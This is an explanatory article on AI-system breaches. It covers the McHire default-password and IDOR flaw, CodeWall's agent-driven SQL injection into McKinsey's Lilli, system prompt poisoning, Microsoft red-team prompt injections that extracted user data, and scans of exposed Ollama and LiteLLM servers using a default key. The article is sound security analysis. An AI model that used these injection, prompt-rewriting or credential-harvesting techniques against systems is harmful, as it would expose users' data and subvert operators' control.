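# Are breaches of AI systems usually novel exploits or ordinary security lapses?

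## What is a breach of an AI system, and when is an attack new?

A breach of an AI system is unauthorised access to its data, functions or instructions. An AI system is a model together with the software, data stores, accounts, tools and suppliers through which people use it. The intruder may be a criminal, or a researcher who reports the problem to the owner, as happened with McHire, McDonald's hiring chatbot, and Lilli, the AI assistant of the consultancy McKinsey. An exposure is a system left open to outsiders, whether or not anyone got in. A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could exploit, so a list of vulnerabilities may not include any breaches.

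AI models are open to attacks that don't apply to other software. They also sit behind websites, databases and cloud accounts, which intruders have been breaking into for decades. Anyone deciding what to secure first needs to know which kind of weakness intruders use, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as new.

### The layers of an AI system

In a hypothetical case, a housing association puts an assistant on its website. Tenants log in, describe a leak and upload a photograph, and the assistant books a repair.

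The model is the central part of an AI system. It is a trained network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. An intruder might want to copy the weights, which are expensive to produce, or to recover private facts from the data used to train them. The housing association probably rents its model from a provider and holds no weights that an intruder could copy.

Before it answers, the model reads the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and documents that the software looks up for each question, such as the association's repair policy. An intruder who reads this text learns how the assistant works and perhaps some confidential policy, while an intruder who can rewrite it controls what the assistant tells every tenant.

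The application is the code that joins these parts: the web page, the interfaces through which other programs send requests, and the tools the model can call, here a booking system. Attackers target it because it lets them act as somebody else. The database behind it holds accounts, photographs and past conversations, which are worth stealing for the same reasons as in any other system. The cloud accounts and keys (strings of characters that identify a paying customer to a provider) let an intruder run models at the association's expense, or reach whatever else the account controls. The last part is the suppliers, from the model's host to the developers of free software libraries. A break-in at one supplier can give an intruder access to many customers' systems.

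Most of these layers would exist without the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists weak authentication and logs containing secrets among the ways deployed systems fail, along with problems specific to language models, such as large numbers of prompts that run up the operator's bill.

### Old weaknesses and AI-specific attacks

The first four terms in the table come from ordinary software security and the last four from research on machine learning.

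| Term | Meaning | Example at the housing association |
|---|---|---|
| Default credentials | A username, password or key that came with a product, or that someone set for testing, and that nobody changed | The administrators' page still accepts "admin" as its password. |
| Broken authorisation | Failure to check whether a logged-in user may see or do what they ask | A tenant changes the number at the end of a web address and reads a neighbour's file. |
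| SQL injection | Database commands typed where the software expects plain data | A visitor enters a command in the search box and gets back the list of tenants. |
| Misconfiguration | Unsafe settings in otherwise sound software | The folder of uploaded photographs is open to anyone who has its address. |
| Prompt injection | Text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions | A repair request contains the words "mark this job as urgent", and the assistant obeys. |
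| Data poisoning | Tampering with the data that trains a model | A contractor slips in false repair records so that the next version favours his firm. |
| Model inversion | Working back from a model's outputs to the data that trained it | Someone questions a model trained on rent records until a tenant's arrears emerge. |
| Adversarial example | An input altered so that a model misjudges it | Faint noise added to a photograph of a sound wall makes the model report damp. |

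Ordinary security weaknesses are common. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a non-profit security group's ranking that draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications, puts broken access control first, misconfiguration second and injection, including SQL injection, fifth. An AI system with a web front end faces these risks in addition to any that come from the model.

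*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, provides a usable test for AI-specific attacks. It defines the field as attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems. Prompt injection, as defined in its glossary, exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. The attack is impossible without a model that reads both.

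### Three meanings of "novel"

Security people often call an attack novel when it uses a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker did not know about and so has had no days to fix. The flaw may still belong to a very old class. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, and cites an example from outside the team. Researchers found that encrypted traffic from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot revealed the length of each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. An eavesdropper could reconstruct the replies from those lengths. Leaks of this kind, called side channels, long predate chatbots. This one was new, but it exploited no weakness in the model and could be fixed only by making the transmission safer.

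"Novel" can also mean that the class of attack exists only because of AI. The red team's example is cross-prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that the model will read.

In the loosest sense, an attack is novel if it uses a known technique on a new target. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a service that processed video with a generative model and relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. The team uploaded a specially made playlist file, which made the service send requests into its own internal network on their behalf. This flaw is called server-side request forgery, and the operators fixed it by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network.

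In the loosest sense, nearly all breaches of AI systems are novel because the systems are recent, so that sense is uninformative. In the zero-day sense, novelty depends on who knew about the flaw and when. That test works tolerably for widely used products such as FFmpeg, but not for custom-built applications, where every flaw is unknown until someone finds it, so a login check that a programmer forgot last week would count as a novel exploit. Only the middle sense, a class of attack that needs AI, is relevant to whether AI has changed how intruders get in. A breach can be new in one sense and old in the others, as the FFmpeg case is, and some disagreements about AI security are probably only about which sense of "novel" is meant.

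### A rule for sorting breaches

The first step in classifying a breach is to identify the entry point, the first weakness that let the intruder in. OWASP similarly prefers root causes, such as misconfiguration, to symptoms, such as leaked data. The second step is to ask whether the attack needed the model or would have worked against a plain web form in the same place. The third is to ask what the model added to the damage.

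A breach is an ordinary lapse if the attack did not need the model and the harm is of the usual sort. An attack is AI-specific if it works only because a model is there. A case is mixed if the attack needs both an ordinary lapse and an AI-specific step, or if the attacker gets in by ordinary means and then does the damage through the model.

Suppose a tenant changes the number in a web address and reads the neighbours' conversations with the repairs assistant. This is an ordinary lapse, because the entry point is broken authorisation, which a website with no model could also have had. People may tell a chatbot more than they would put on a form, which makes the loss worse, but the model played no part in the theft. If the same flaw lets the tenant rewrite the assistant's instructions so that it asks everyone for their bank details, the case is mixed, because the attacker now uses the model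 to cause harm. If the tenant only types a message that gets the assistant to recite its confidential instructions, the attack is AI-specific.

Some cases will stay arguable. If the tenant persuades the assistant to read out a neighbour's file, the attack depends on a model that can be persuaded, but somebody also gave the assistant access to every file. The case seems mixed, though a reader who blames only the model would call it AI-specific.

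Others have drawn this distinction before. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes an earlier survey that divided the vulnerabilities of language models into AI-inherent and non-AI-inherent ones, and Bullwinkel and colleagues separate existing risks, typically in the system, from novel ones, typically in the model. The rule adds a fixed order of questions. Two published tallies, neither of which counts breaches, differ enough to show why that order is needed. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cite a dataset of 500 attacks in which 53.6% aimed at the model, 35.2% at data and 11.2% at deployment. The dataset collects adversarial attacks, which made this result almost inevitable. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, examined 753 security discussions among developers of AI projects and found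 nearly the reverse, with 945 mentions of issues in the surrounding software and 339 in outside tools, against 164 in models and 77 in data. Their count includes 325 compatibility problems, many of them simply crashes.

### Why researchers expected mathematical attacks

Academic work on attacking machine learning developed around an attacker who makes small changes to a model's input to fool it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could trick a simple spam filter while leaving the message readable. About a decade later, two groups independently found a general method for making such changes that also worked on neural networks.

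The method treats an attack as an optimisation problem. Let x be an input, such as an image, and let the loss L measure how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker wants a change δ, too small for a person to notice, that makes L as large as possible. The gradient of L with respect to x gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, a well-known recipe, takes a single step, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL), where ε caps the change to each pixel. Computing the gradient directly requires full access to the model. Researchers accepted the assumption of full access because, as Biggio and Roli explain, it lets them test a model against the worst case, an attacker who knows everything.

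Researchers also had a good empirical reason to think this way. In most of computer security, people devise the best attacks, with software as an aid. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) recounts how machine learning researchers found that algorithms that needed little computation broke the defences of image models far more effectively than any person could. When these researchers turned to language models, they approached them as if the problem were the same.

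At a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany in July 2022, people from industry kept remarking that real attackers guess. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) that grew out of those discussions, argues that attackers in practice use simple tactics and that security teams had therefore given low priority to defences against mathematical attacks.

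Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) said in a conference talk that they first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 samples according to the talk, or 4,600 according to Vassilev and colleagues. Most were unlike anything in the training data. From the rest, the researchers examined 100 that seemed built to evade the detector. The makers of these samples had cropped, masked or blurred images, or stretched a company's logo.

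A second case was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers, not all of which use machine learning. A spammer has to get past every layer and may never learn which one stopped the message, so they get little feedback for estimating a gradient. The third was a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The usual measure of attacks leaves out the time they take. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that the group found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave any cost in money.

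The paper proves less than its title suggests, and the talk ends with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The phishing sample consists of pages the detector was unsure about, so it could miss the most successful gradient attacks, which the detector might pass with confidence and no analyst would then see. Fooling a spam or phishing filter is also not a breach in the sense of unauthorised access, so the paper is good evidence about attackers' habits but only indirect evidence about how they get into AI systems.

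Later work has mostly strengthened the claim about habits. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and found that academics had staged some of them without malice, and that defences outside machine learning could largely have dealt with others. After more than 80 operations, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient methods and sometimes better, though their evidence covers what works against one company's products, not what criminals try. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of any confirmed gradient attack on network intrusion detectors, but it repeated the old finding without a new search.

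*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a complicating case, in which an attacker makes random changes, keeps the best and repeats. The attacker computes no gradients but still runs an algorithm against the model.

A simple attack is not necessarily an ordinary security lapse. In one Microsoft operation, the red team used prompt injections in less common languages to discover a product's internal functions, planted another injection that made the model write a script to call them, and then ran the script to extract private user data. The team wrote every injection by hand and computed no gradients, but the attack was possible only because the product used a model. Apruzzese and colleagues give good reason to doubt that intruders rely on advanced mathematics, but they don't show how often intruders use plain language to break in through the model.

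## How did researchers get into McDonald's hiring chatbot and McKinsey's AI assistant?

In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, tried to break into McDonald's hiring chatbot by talking to it. When that failed, they got in through the staff login. Eight months later a start-up called CodeWall used an AI agent, a model that can use tools and take actions, to try to break into McKinsey's assistant, Lilli. The agent reached the database through a flaw in an ordinary web request. Carroll and Curry and CodeWall each published an account, and in both cases the company replied, so the steps and the disputes are fairly easy to follow.

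### McHire

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees take job applications through McHire, where applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. Olivia asks for their contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. Carroll and Curry (2025) write in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* that they took an interest after people on Reddit complained about the bot's nonsensical answers. Their review took a few hours.

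Carroll and Curry began by applying for a job at their local McDonald's. They gave their details to Olivia, the hiring chatbot, and took a personality test on whether phrases such as "enjoys overtime" described them. The application then stalled, apparently until a person could review it. They tried prompt injection on Olivia, but the bot seemed to pick from a list of set replies, and they found nothing else worth attacking on the applicants' side of the site. The failed attempt is only weak evidence that the bot was secure, because they don't say how many prompts they tried and a bot limited to set replies could reveal little anyway.

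Next they looked at the page where restaurant owners log in. It directed McDonald's staff to single sign-on, a company-wide login that the employer controls, but it also had a smaller link for "Paradox team members". The researchers typed 123456 as both the username and the password, which logged them in as administrators of a test restaurant whose employees all worked for Paradox.ai.

The researchers had found nothing of value so far, because a test restaurant has no real applicants. To see how the software handled an application, they applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and opened their own file from the employer's side. The page fetched the file with a request containing a number, the lead_id, which was about 64,185,742 for their test applicant. When they lowered the number and resent the request, the server returned the details of a real McDonald's applicant.

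This flaw is an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), a common form of broken authorisation. Each record held the applicant's name, email address, phone number, home address and everything they had entered on the forms. It also held a login token that would let anyone log in to the applicants' side of the site as that person and read the raw chat.

The IDOR was the more serious of the two flaws. According to Carroll and Curry, anyone with a McHire account and access to any inbox could have retrieved the same data. That presumably includes restaurant managers with legitimate logins. A strong password on the test account would have stopped these two researchers but left the records open to many other people.

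Paradox.ai published no contact for reporting security problems, so the pair emailed whoever they could find. They sent their report to Paradox.ai and McDonald's at 5:46 pm Eastern time on 30 June. McDonald's answered at 6:24, and by 7:31 the password no longer worked. The researchers asked for an update the following evening, and about half an hour later, at 10:18, Paradox.ai confirmed that it had fixed both problems. The company says the repair took a few hours, which may be true, since it could have finished well before it told them.

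### What "64 million" counts

Carroll and Curry wrote that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. The figure comes from the lead_id of their test application. SecurityWeek's *McDonald's Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications* explains that this appeared to be an order number, so the application was roughly the 64-millionth. But the system numbered applications rather than people, and one person can apply many times. Carroll and Curry applied twice during their review. The sequence may also have gaps. The number of people must be lower than 64 million, and only Paradox.ai could say how much lower.

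In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox.ai calls the records "chat interactions (NOT job applications)" and says that most had no link to a candidate and held no personal information. The company says the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. That share is higher than the company's claim would suggest, but seven records, probably all recent ones, are too few to test it.

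An intruder could therefore have collected at most 64 million records by counting down, while the researchers saw the details of five people. SecurityWeek changed its headline because nobody had leaked the data online. Paradox.ai also says that, according to its records, no other outsider used the test account, which had been idle since 2019. That doesn't rule out the possibility that somebody with a different McHire login had found the same flaw.

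The test account survived for six years partly because nobody was clearly responsible for removing it. Paradox.ai admits that its penetration tests, in which a company pays people to attack its systems, missed the flaw in the interface. In February 2019 the firm had announced that it had passed two demanding security audits, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. When Krebs on Security (2025) asked about this, Paradox.ai replied that it had not held its contractors to its internal standards at the time. *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes two consultants on who was responsible. One places the responsibility first on Paradox.ai, which created the account for testing. He adds that McDonald's should have demanded proof that no default passwords remained, although the account was outside McDonald's single sign-on. The other says that such failures often happen because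 customer and supplier each assume the other will handle the problem.

Paradox.ai described the oversight as an isolated incident, but Krebs on Security gives some reason to doubt that. In June 2025, malware on a Paradox.ai developer's own device stole hundreds of passwords, most of them weak and reused. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. The company says few of the stolen passwords still worked.

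McHire is an ordinary lapse under the sorting rule. The only part of the attack that involved the chatbot failed. The intruders got in with default credentials and then exploited broken authorisation, and both steps would have worked on a job site that collected applications with a plain form.

### Lilli

McKinsey launched its AI assistant, Lilli, in 2023 for a staff of more than 40,000, who use it to analyse documents, search the firm's past research and ask questions about their work. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* (2026) reports that Lilli handles more than 500,000 prompts a month. CodeWall says its agent had only a domain name, with no password or inside knowledge, when it attacked on 28 February 2026.

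The agent first found the documentation for Lilli's programming interface, which McKinsey had left publicly accessible. The documentation described more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a system accepts particular kinds of request. Of these, 22 did not require a login, and one of those 22 saved users' search queries to the database.

Requests to such an endpoint often arrive as JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. Lilli's developers had taken the standard precaution with the values, which OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains. The programmer writes the database command in advance, with a placeholder for each value, and passes the values in separately. The database then treats each value as data, even if it contains SQL commands. Placeholders can't stand in for table or column names, however, because those names are part of the command. CodeWall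 says Lilli's software pasted the field names from each request directly into the SQL.

CodeWall did not publish the real query, but an invented one shows the flaw. A browser sends a search, and the software turns it into a command:

```
Request:  {"topic": "pricing"}
Command:  INSERT INTO searches (topic) VALUES (?)
```

The question mark is the placeholder, and the word "pricing" travels separately. Now somebody changes the field name:

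```
Request:  {"any words here": "pricing"}
Command:  INSERT INTO searches (any words here) VALUES (?)
```

The value is as safe as before, but the sender has written part of the command. These words would only cause an error, whereas valid SQL could make the database do something its owner never intended.

Lilli's error messages repeated the field names exactly, so the agent inferred that the names were reaching the SQL. It then made fifteen "blind" attempts, in which it couldn't see the query and had to work out its structure from the responses. Each error revealed a little more, until the responses contained live data. The agent also used an IDOR to read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall says it had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that the model had cost $20 to run.

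OWASP recommends two measures that would have helped. A program that must take column names from outside should accept only those on a fixed list, and an application's database account should have only the rights it needs. An endpoint that saves searches has no reason to change anything else, so if CodeWall's description is accurate, McKinsey had neither protection in place.

### Why Lilli is a hard case

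The attack on Lilli has some claim to be novel, even though it used SQL injection, which CodeWall calls "one of the oldest bug classes in the book". Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. When CodeWall ran ZAP, a widely used free scanner, against Lilli, it also found nothing.

*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a sceptical commentary by an outsider, notes that most security tests try hostile values but ignore field names, so many assessments could miss a flaw in the handling of field names like Lilli's. It was still a known kind of mistake. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, cites OWASP's advice on column names and a published flaw in Payload CMS, a program for managing websites, as signs that the pattern is plausible and not exotic. D'Angelo's company,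 Promptfoo, sells security tests for AI systems, so he had no obvious commercial reason to play down AI's role in the breach.

The flaw was a zero-day, since McKinsey evidently didn't know of it, but it belonged to a known class and had nothing to do with Lilli being an AI system. A hotel-booking site with the same endpoint would have been just as vulnerable.

More unusually, CodeWall found the flaw with an AI agent. *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar result, in which an agent from the security company Wiz found a serious flaw at the data company Snowflake that a standard scan had missed. Agents like these may make old, overlooked flaws easier to find, but they don't make the flaws AI-specific. A patient human tester could have sent the same requests, and under the sorting rule, an attack is AI-specific only if it needs the model in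 the target.

CodeWall also plays up the agent's independence, writing that it "autonomously" suggested McKinsey as a target. But Price told The Stack that he had asked a model to list high-profile organisations that published guidelines for reporting security flaws and met a few other criteria.

### Rewriting the assistant's instructions

CodeWall says the agent's findings included 95 model configurations across 12 types of model. The configurations showed which models Lilli ran on and what McKinsey had instructed it to do and to refuse. An attacker who read them would know which restrictions to work around.

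Write access was potentially much worse, because McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the same database. According to CodeWall, an intruder could have rewritten them with a single database command, without releasing new code. Lilli might then have given skewed financial advice, or included confidential details in answers that consultants would paste into documents for clients.

The damage would have reached far more people than a typical prompt injection does. Guo and Cai explain in *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) that a malicious instruction in one user's message generally spoils the answer to that message or similar ones, while one in the system prompt can affect every later answer to every user. In their experiments, altered system prompts made several language models perform worse on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and the attacker needed no special trick to overcome the models'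 safety training. Guo and Cai assume the attacker can already edit the system prompt, and they name ordinary software flaws as one way to gain that access. CodeWall says it had found such a flaw.

Something similar has happened to a public chatbot, though apparently through an insider. On 14 May 2025 somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, without authorisation. VentureBeat reported that Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under posts on unrelated subjects, such as business software. Its maker, xAI, said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. Users noticed quickly because the replies were public and bizarre. If Lilli had understated one kind of risk in its advice on mergers, consultants might have taken much longer to notice.

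CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail" is too strong. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* points out that this depends on whether the owner logs database changes and keeps old versions of the prompts, which some organisations do. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), a commentary from the business school's Accountable AI Lab, recommends version histories and integrity checks so that a company can spot and reverse unauthorised changes.

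Wharton's commentary and a security director quoted in The Stack both say that 95 system prompts were writable, which is more specific than CodeWall's own claim. CodeWall lists 95 configurations among the agent's findings and says separately that the prompts were in the database the agent could write to. It is unclear how many prompts an intruder could have changed, and CodeWall does not claim to have changed any.

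### How much did the agent reach?

CodeWall had a commercial interest in publicizing the break-in. Its post ends by inviting companies to try its product, and Price told the Financial Times, in *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, that he was the company's only employee. By October 2026 the firm had raised $4 million, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* cited the McKinsey break-in as a demonstration of what the agents could do. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the numbers, though it doesn't make the account false.

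CodeWall's largest totals are 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The sceptical commentary criticises CodeWall for not distinguishing between what an intruder could have reached, what the agent opened and what it copied. CodeWall published no screenshots and none of the commands it sent, so the totals could be counts of database rows, which an intruder can obtain without reading any messages. The commentary also questions the two-hour timetable because blind SQL injection is normally slow, though it acknowledges that detailed error messages could have sped up the process.

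A person close to McKinsey disputed the claim about the files, telling the Financial Times that the firm stored them elsewhere and that they were "never at risk". If so, the agent saw only a list of file names. CodeWall says the names alone were sensitive and also mentions direct download links. It told the newspaper that its agent stopped trying to open files after it discovered the flaws.

McKinsey (2026) said in a statement on 11 March that it had confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed". This is compatible with much of CodeWall's account. The first live record CodeWall describes was an employee's identifier, which is not client data, and the 46.5 million messages may have been accessible without anyone opening them. McKinsey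 neither confirmed nor disputed CodeWall's totals in the statement. Price says that McKinsey proofread and amended the blog post before it was published. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, but only Price has described that exchange.

The two sides also seem to disagree about whether CodeWall had permission. Price argues that McKinsey's published policy on reporting flaws amounted to authorisation. McKinsey's statement refers to "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party", and the word "other" suggests that the firm considered CodeWall unauthorised. Nobody has confirmed whether the policy covered Lilli's live database. If it did, this was an authorised test and, strictly speaking, not a breach.

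McKinsey's admission makes it almost certain that the flaw was real. The details depend heavily on CodeWall, whose own post was the only report the AI Incident Database listed when it filed the case as *Incident 1412*. The database's automatic classifier also labels AI as the main cause, which is misleading if "AI" means Lilli. The agent entered through an endpoint with no login and exploited an SQL injection flaw, and neither step needed Lilli's model. By CodeWall's account, the agent then only looked at data. On those facts, the Lilli breach was an ordinary security lapse like the one at McHire. It would have become a mixed case if anyone had used the access to rewrite a prompt. McKinsey's statement covers only client data, so it leaves open whether someone had done that in the two years before CodeWall got in.

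## How many AI services are left open to anyone on the internet?

Nobody has a reliable total. Counts of open servers running one popular program, Ollama, range from about 1,100 to 175,000, depending on who counted, when and how. The scans behind these counts still add to the McHire and Lilli cases because they apply the same simple test to thousands of systems at once.

### How a scan works

There are about 4.3 billion traditional internet addresses, so a program can try them all. At each address, it checks for a response on a particular port, a numbered channel that one kind of software normally uses. Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own machine, uses port 11434. The scanning program then sends a harmless request, such as one for a list of the models on the server. If the server returns the list without requiring a password, the researcher counts it as open. Many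 researchers skip the address and port checks and search Shodan, a commercial index of machines already found to respond.

Other scans look for servers by name. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes how the security company Intruder searched public logs of website certificates for addresses beginning with "ai." or "llm." and for the names of some popular AI programs. This search gave about a million services to test, but it misses any server whose owner chose a less obvious name.

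A scan shows only that a server responded to an outside request that day. It can't show whether an attacker had already been there, and often it can't show whether the server held anything worth taking. Intruder sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers. Some replies suggested that the model dealt with people's health or managed a company's cloud systems, but the researchers thought it would be wrong to look further. Some open servers are also honeypots, decoys that security researchers put online to watch attackers.

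A more important limitation is that scans can easily check thousands of machines for a missing login, but not for susceptibility to prompt injection. They would therefore tend to find ordinary lapses even if AI-specific weaknesses outnumbered them, so they can't show which is more common.

Honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks, show some of what attackers try. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports roughly 3,900 honeypot requests from 73 internet addresses to the administrators' side of LiteLLM, a program that manages access to AI models. Some senders were guessing default keys. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes honeypots run by Wiz, where attackers mined cryptocurrency, tried to extract credentials and attempted "blind prompt injection", an attack specific to AI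 systems. It is unknown how often these attempts succeed against real servers.

### The example key "sk-1234"

A company that uses several AI models may put a gateway between its own software and the model providers. The gateway forwards each request, tracks spending and stores the keys to the company's paid accounts with the providers. LiteLLM is a popular free gateway, and about a third of cloud environments have it, according to Wiz's data.

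In February 2026 Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on Shodan and tested whether they would accept "sk-1234", the example administrator key in LiteLLM's setup guide. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6% either accepted it or required no authentication. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026), 191 of these 294 gateways had no key set and would have accepted anything, and the other 103, about 3% of the sample, had kept the example key. LiteLLM turns on authentication only when an administrator key is set, so in older versions every visitor to a gateway without one was an administrator.

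An administrator of a LiteLLM gateway can read the stored keys for every model provider, which is enough for LLMjacking, running models at the victim's expense. They can also see the prompts and replies that pass through and use any tools the company has connected. Wiz tested whether an intruder could also get into the cloud account where the gateway runs. LiteLLM lets an administrator create a route that forwards requests to any address. Cloud machines can usually reach an internal address that provides their temporary credentials, so Wiz pointed a route there and read the credentials. The technique resembles the request forgery that Microsoft's red team used on a video service. The Hacker News found no report of anyone using it against a real company.

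LiteLLM's developers don't regard this route as a vulnerability, because they assume that administrators are trustworthy. They fixed a second problem, which let an administrator submit Python code and gain full control of the container, the sealed-off environment where the gateway runs. They rated it low in severity because it requires a privileged account. That rating is reasonable for a gateway with a proper key, but any visitor to the 294 gateways that Wiz found had that level of access.

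Wiz also found a flaw that let attackers in without a valid key. LiteLLM handles connections to outside tools separately, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When the key in such a request failed the check, LiteLLM let the request through anyway, in case the key belonged to another service. Sending the letter "a" as the key was enough to open a session. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since listed it among flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It is an ordinary authentication mistake, but it occurred in code that exists only to connect models to tools.

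There is no reliable current count of gateways that accept the default key. Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 gateways, nearly thirty times as many as six months earlier, but most of them appeared to be honeypots or test systems.

### Counting open model servers

LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 Ollama servers that required no login. Anyone could run their models for free and in some cases copy the weights, including those of models that companies had trained further for their own use. About 1,000 ran old versions with a known flaw that lets an attacker control the server software. TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* reports a total about fourteen times as large, which is too wide a gap for both totals to measure the same thing. It also says that attackers already use some of these servers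 to generate spam and malware.

An open server may also have no model to run. In 2025 researchers at Cisco found about 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, and Tailscale, a company that sells private networking, notes that some 80% of them had no model available, though outsiders could still have uploaded one. Cisco's and Intruder's results don't establish that the problem is growing, although Marr compares them and concludes that it is. Intruder queried only servers that listed a model, and 31% of those answered its "Hello". Cisco's percentage, which Marr gives as 18%, appears to be the share of all the servers it found that had a model to run.

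Rates for different programs within one study are more informative:

| Program | Use | Found online | Open without a proper key or login | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs models | over 5,200 | 1,652 | about 31% | Marr |
| LiteLLM | Gateway to model providers | 3,074 | 294 | 9.6% | Shriki |
| Langflow | Builds AI workflows | over 300 | 25 | about 8% | Marr |
| Flowise | Builds AI workflows | over 2,650 | 92 | about 3% | Marr |
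| Open WebUI | Chat page for models | over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% | Marr |

A small number of open services can still include serious cases. One open Flowise server showed the complete workings of a commercial chatbot service and a list of the server's stored credentials, although the software hid their values. Marr points out that an attacker could have changed the workflows or corrupted the answers, which would have turned an ordinary lapse into a mixed case.

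Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports a broader count by Mysterium VPN, whose researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% were behind an HTTP authentication gate, a check that a web server makes before it answers a request. The other 98% were not necessarily open, because many applications show their own login page instead. Some services are also meant for the public. Mysterium sells private internet connections and, like most firms that publish such counts, benefits from worry about exposure. That incentive is no reason to dismiss the counts, but it probably helps explain why headlines favour the largest available number.

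### Conversations in open storage

Scans of model servers miss the databases and folders where AI services keep what users type. In January 2026 an independent researcher called Harry reported that he could read the database of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to other companies' models. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people and extracted about a million to analyse. The app stored its data on Google's Firebase, and its settings let almost anyone register as an "authenticated" user and read the files. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) calls this a well-known misconfiguration. The developer fixed it within hours.

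The AI service 302.ai left a storage bucket, a kind of online folder, open to outsiders. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files in it, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Those logs make up less than 1% of the files but presumably account for much of the harm. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider got in, so this is an exposure rather than a breach like Harry's access to Chat & Ask AI.

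IntelFusions' *Logistics platform left fleet data and passwords exposed* (2026) describes a December 2026 case in which the flaw had no visible connection to AI. The servers of an "AI-powered" service for transport companies, apparently in India, answered requests without checking for a login. One reply contained 1,671 user accounts with readable passwords, and the security firm CloudSEK confirmed that passwords from the list worked.

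### Applications that AI tools wrote

Coding assistants let people with no training publish working applications, and several security firms scanned these applications in 2026. They are relevant here because AI may have introduced any flaws in them, though many are not AI systems themselves. A parking app that an AI tool wrote, for example, may contain no model.

UpGuard studied Supabase, a database service that AI coding tools often use. A website built on Supabase includes a key in its code that any visitor can find. The key is meant to be public, because rules in the database are supposed to limit which rows each visitor can read. If the developer gives anonymous visitors access to a table but sets no rules for its rows, anyone with the key can read the whole table.

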